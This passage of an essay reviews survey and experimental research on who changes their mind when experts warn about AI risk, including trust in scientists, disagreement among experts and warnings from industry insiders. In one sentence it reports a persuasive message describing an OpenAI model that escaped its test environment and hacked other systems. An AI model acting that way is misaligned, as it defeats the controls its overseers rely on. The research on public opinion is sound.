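Researchers could separate the two motives by asking people how much they identify with the technology industry and how much of their income depends on it. If identity matters, enthusiasts with no money at stake should also dismiss the dangers, and those who know more about AI should dismiss them more firmly. If money matters, people with jobs or shares in AI companies should be the most dismissive, whether or not they identify with the industry. None of these surveys measured both. The identity explanation also requires people in the field to share a position, but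 they disagree about the gravest dangers, and some of the loudest warnings come from the people who developed the technology.

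## Who changes their mind when experts warn about AI

To learn who would worry more about AI after a scientist's warning, researchers have to give a warning to a randomly chosen group and compare its members with people who didn't get one. Surveys can't show this because they only compare people who already hold different opinions. In the few such experiments on AI, warnings raised concern slightly on average. The researchers have reported almost nothing about whether people respond differently if they trust scientists, know more about AI or work in the industry.

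### Holding a belief and responding to a warning

A trait can predict what people believe without predicting how they respond to new information. An equation like the earlier one separates the two:

Concern = b0 + b1·T + b2·M + b3·(T×M)

T is trust in scientists, 0 for low and 1 for high. M is 1 for people who received the warning and 0 for people who didn't. b1 is the gap in concern between trusting and distrustful people before any warning. The warning raises concern by b2 among distrustful people and by b2 + b3 among trusting people. Ordinary surveys can estimate b1 but not b2 or b3. The table shows two invented cases, with concern measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

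| | Low trust, before → after | High trust, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trust predicts belief only (b1 = 2, b2 = 1, b3 = 0) | 4 → 5 | 6 → 7 |
| Trust predicts response only (b1 = 0, b2 = 0, b3 = 2) | 5 → 5 | 5 → 7 |

In the second case, a survey taken before the warning would find no link between trust and concern, even though only trusting people would respond to the warning. So we can't infer who would listen to a warning from the weak links between regard for science and worry about AI.

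People who trust scientists can be more convinced that AI is risky yet respond less to a new warning, because they may have already heard similar warnings and adjusted their opinions. People who distrust scientists could change their opinions more, but they have less reason to. Researchers can randomly assign warnings but not trust, so even a well-measured b3 might reflect education or something else that goes with trust.

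### One scientist, two positions

An expert's warning is unlikely to persuade people who don't consider the speaker an expert. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, tested whether that judgment depends on what the expert says. They showed 1,500 American adults the photograph and résumé of an invented scientist with a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Each participant also read one of two randomly assigned excerpts from his book. In one he wrote that climate change was an established danger, and in the other that the evidence was still unsettled. Participants then said whether they considered him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

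When a scientist called climate change an established danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely to accept him. Changing the excerpt moved the gap between the groups by more than 120 points, although his qualifications stayed the same. The same pattern appeared with scientists who took positions on nuclear waste and concealed-handgun laws.

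This helps explain how both sides of the climate dispute can believe that scientists agree with them, since people may count only the scientists whose views they like. Braman concluded that more trust in scientists would not solve the problem by itself, since people can trust scientists a lot and still disagree about who counts as one.

The researchers measured what participants thought of the scientist but didn't measure whether he changed their minds about the climate. The experiment also can't rule out prior beliefs as the explanation.

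The result implies that politics should have had little effect on whether people discounted warnings about AI in 2025, when Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI and had similar opinions of AI scientists. It also implies that if worry about AI becomes a Democratic position, Republicans will start to doubt the credentials of scientists who express it. If individualists and egalitarians both still favor AI, as they did in 2021, people who hold both values should be the most skeptical of a scientist who calls it dangerous. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with an AI scientist.

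### What happens when people read warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers ran three online studies between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

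The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of what AI is capable of causing, compared with the control group. In the third study, Hoes and Gilardi used both a 5-point and a 10-point scale.

| | First study, 1 to 5 | Third study, 1 to 5 | Third study, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks | +0.28 | +0.25 | +0.31 (not significant) |
| Immediate harms | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.14 (not significant) |

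"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the large number of tests. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of the 5-point scale. That is a small effect, but participants had read only five short items, and their existing views about AI could have limited the headlines' influence. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction made people less concerned about present harms, which participants rated as more likely throughout.

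Their article gives no results by trust in scientists, education, technical knowledge or employment in the industry. They also did not vary who gave the warning. Because they balanced their samples for ideology and published their data, other researchers should be able to check whether liberals and conservatives responded differently.

Even experiments of this size can miss differences between groups. Suppose that the four groups in the third study had 1,200 people each, that half of each group trusted scientists, and that answers on the 5-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2. These are assumptions, not published figures. To have an 80% chance of detection, the difference between the warning's effects on the two halves would have to be at least

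2.8 × 1.2 × √(4 / 600) = 0.27

That is slightly more than the warning's average effect on everyone. If the headlines moved trusting people by 0.35 points and distrustful people by 0.15, the study would detect the difference only about half the time.

Warnings seem to be less persuasive when people also hear counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a study of about 570 people by AI Impacts, a research group. When participants read arguments for existential risk with counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3% on average. The size of the change also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so shifts this small are weak evidence.

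People also cite evidence that isn't experimental. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A few days later, Jamie Elsey and David Moss polled 2,407 American adults for the research organization Rethink Priorities, and they reported the results in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023). They estimate that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Elsey and Moss randomized only the order of the questions and answers. Everyone in the poll read the statement, so there is no unwarned group to compare them with.

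Elsey and Moss had also asked about worry in April, before the statement came out. At that time, 71% of adults worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all, compared with 68% in June. Worry hardly changed, although many people may not have heard of the statement. The only difference between groups that they describe is by age, with people aged 18 to 24 the most likely to disagree with the statement.

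People who rejected the statement mostly gave reasons that had little to do with who had signed it. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common theme was that other problems deserve priority. In 23.4% of the answers, people rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and in 8.8% they said that humans would keep it under control. But people aren't always aware of their real reasons, and someone who distrusts the signers might find it easier to say that climate change is more urgent.

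*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested several themes for messages about AI on 1,063 people. Jobs and children worked best, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The researchers want to mobilize the public, so they looked for the themes that move people most. Their results don't show whether people accept an expert's judgment.

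In July and August 2026, the commercial research firm Engagious played messages to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety rules worked with all four groups. The argument began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes. This suggests that conservatives weren't rejecting warnings about AI as a liberal cause, but focus groups are small and there was no control group.

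In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people responded most to political statements about automation that went against their earlier opinion. This would make sense if people respond most to arguments they haven't yet considered. The experiment doesn't show whether people respond the same way to scientists' warnings of catastrophe.

### Newcomers and specialists

If people change their minds mainly because they hear new arguments, those who know little about AI risk should change their views more than those who know the subject well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports this pattern among 89 people surveyed before and after a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it.

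These percentages are based on very few people. The researchers give a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the newcomers, which is what you get if nine people all move in the same direction when either direction is equally likely (2⁹ = 512). Nine people are 60% of fifteen, so the finding seems to rest on about fifteen newcomers. The audience had also chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. People who answer the same question twice in an evening may guess what the organizers hope to see, and newcomers may be more inclined to answer accordingly.

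A randomized study found that specialists' views on AI changed little in either direction after they read expert warnings. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning rated nine statements about AI, and 87 of them continued past a short reading. Each person read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level machines.

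Concern rose slightly but not significantly after the readings, and the warnings had much the same effect as the magazine article. With about 22 people per text, Field could easily have missed a shift as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found in the public. Participants considered Russell's text the most convincing. His reputation as a scientist may have helped, but the texts also differed in argument and style.

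The specialists' opinions before they read anything differed far more. The table gives average agreement, from 1 to 5, with two of the statements.

| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The academics and the industry staff held similar views, so this is weak evidence that working for a company makes people dismiss the danger. Fewer than twenty participants worked in industry, and Field does not report whether they responded to the readings differently from the academics.

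Specialists who knew the concepts used in safety research were also more concerned. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The better specialists knew this concept, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of -0.23). Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, and recommends explaining the basic concepts first. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to study its dangers, which would produce the same correlation. The experiment does not support the idea that a single reading is enough to change minds, though it tested only a five-minute text.

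### A warning from vaccine research

Research on COVID-19 vaccines in Poland gives the clearest demonstration that a trait can be linked to what people believe but not to how they respond to what experts say. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, first asked 699 people to estimate what percentage of medical scientists considered the vaccines safe. People who gave higher estimates worried much less about the vaccines and had more confidence in them. These links were stronger among people who trusted scientists, while political ideology made little difference.

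Czarnek and Kossowska ran two experiments, on 612 and 1,051 people, to test whether people would accept the vaccines if they learned how many scientists did, especially people who trust scientists. They told some participants that 97% of medical scientists considered the vaccines safe and, in the second experiment, also effective. They told the others that 97% of medical scientists recommend regular brushing and flossing, or gave them a similar message.

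The message raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by about 9 points in the first experiment, and the estimates were still about 6 points higher a week later. In the second experiment, it raised them by about 10 points. But the message had no consistent effect on worry about the vaccines, belief that they work or support for vaccination rules, and in the second experiment it did not change people's intention to get vaccinated. The researchers found no evidence that perceiving more agreement changed people's attitudes, even among those who trusted scientists.

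People with low trust revised their estimates of what scientists think more than people with high trust did. Among participants in the second experiment who answered only after seeing the message, the message raised estimates by 16 points for people with low trust and by 7 points for people with high trust. People with low trust had started with lower estimates and had more to learn. They accepted the news about what scientists think but kept their own opinion of the vaccines.

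The original correlation could also have arisen because people's opinions of the vaccine shaped their beliefs about what scientists think. Someone who likes the vaccine will naturally assume that scientists like it too if they trust scientists, but has less reason to if they have a low opinion of them. Opinion of the vaccine and perceived consensus would then be most strongly correlated among people who trust scientists, even if hearing what scientists think had persuaded no one.

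The result may not carry over to AI, because the vaccines had been widely available for months and most Poles had made up their minds. Czarnek and Kossowska point to an earlier experiment, run soon after the vaccines became available, in which a similar message had a small effect on people who had underestimated the agreement. Opinions about AI may still be open to change. The message also annoyed some people, particularly those who distrusted scientists, but it did not turn them against the vaccines.

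### When experts disagree

No one could honestly write the same message about the danger of extinction from AI, because there is no 97% agreement among experts to report. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of their lists, and dangerous capabilities were on 21.6%. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5% of the lists (3 / 24). UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries and concludes that most of them are not mainly worried about an existential threat.

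In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what the experts disagree about. They had several language models break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many guests from AI, into conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

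The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker and asked whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs were contradictory, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. This means listeners can often agree with both sides about jobs, but usually not about existential risk.

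The two sides seldom disputed current facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers the danger overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, agree about the current state of the technology. They also agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects developers to improve AI gradually and counter each new danger as it appears, while Yampolskiy thinks people may not get a second chance after a failure.

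Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be what persuaded them. Still, the findings suggest that trust matters more for AI than for vaccines. A trial can show whether a vaccine is safe, and skeptics can ask to see the results, but nobody can yet check a forecast about machines that don't exist, so most people have to decide whose judgment to rely on. Koçak and colleagues think evidence could settle disagreements about causes, since these aren't conflicts of values. But they note that an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months produced little agreement.

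Disagreement could also reverse what trust does to the public. Suppose that four people each start with a 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Two trust scientists completely and adopt their estimates, and two ignore them. If all experts say 20%, both trusting people end up at 20%. Now suppose that half the experts say 30% and the other half say 2%. One trusting person finds the worried experts more credible and gives them 80% of the weight, while the other gives them 20%:

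0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24%

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 8%

The two people who trust scientists are now 16 points apart, while the two who ignore scientists still agree. Trust narrows disagreement when experts agree, but it can widen it when experts disagree and people choose the ones whose conclusions suit them, as participants did in the 2011 experiment. In a survey, the gap would then be wider among people who trust scientists more, much as the gap on climate change is wider among people with higher science literacy.

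People might instead take the disagreement as a sign that nobody knows, and stop listening. The AI Impacts result, in which counterarguments canceled the effect of warnings, fits this reaction. Another reasonable response is to give all the experts equal weight, which would raise a person's estimate from 10% to 16%.

### When the warning comes from inside

Some people who warn about AI build it or work for companies that do. Critics whom Hoes and Gilardi cite argue that talk of extinction serves those companies by drawing attention away from harms they are already causing. But people usually take an admission more seriously when it goes against the speaker's interests, and an employee who says the company's product could be disastrous may be risking their career.

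Bayes' rule shows how much the effect of a warning depends on the motive a listener assumes the speaker has. The listener again starts with a 10% estimate that the danger is real. For each speaker, the table gives invented probabilities of a warning if the danger is real and if it is not, and the listener's estimate after hearing the warning.

| Speaker, as the listener sees them | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Estimate after the warning |
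|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scientist | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Employee risking a career | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| Executive promoting a powerful product | 60% | 50% | 12% |

For the employee, the calculation is (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40%. Employees rarely speak out, but their warnings are strong evidence because they would hardly ever give one without cause. The executive's warning is almost no evidence to this listener, who thinks the executive would give it with or without cause.

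Two people who trust scientists equally could therefore hear the same warning from someone at an AI company and reach very different conclusions, because their opinions of business would matter more. People suspicious of large companies might take the warning as an admission that the technology is dangerous, or as advertising. People who admire the companies might believe it because they respect the speaker, or might assume that anyone so capable will also solve the problem. Surveys that ask only about trust in scientists would not measure these differences.

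The same reasoning applies to reassurance. An executive who says AI is safe has an obvious reason to say so, and listeners who notice it should hardly change their estimate of the risk. An independent scientist's reassurance should count for more.

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI warning from a university scientist, a company employee and a chief executive and compared the responses of people with different levels of trust. None seems to have told people how many experts consider AI dangerous and measured whether their own concern changed, either. The first experiment would need a fourth group that reads no warning. Under the earlier assumptions about the 5-point scale, detecting a 0.2-point difference between the responses of trusting and distrustful people would take about 2,260 people per group, or about 9,000 in total, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi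 recruited across their three studies.
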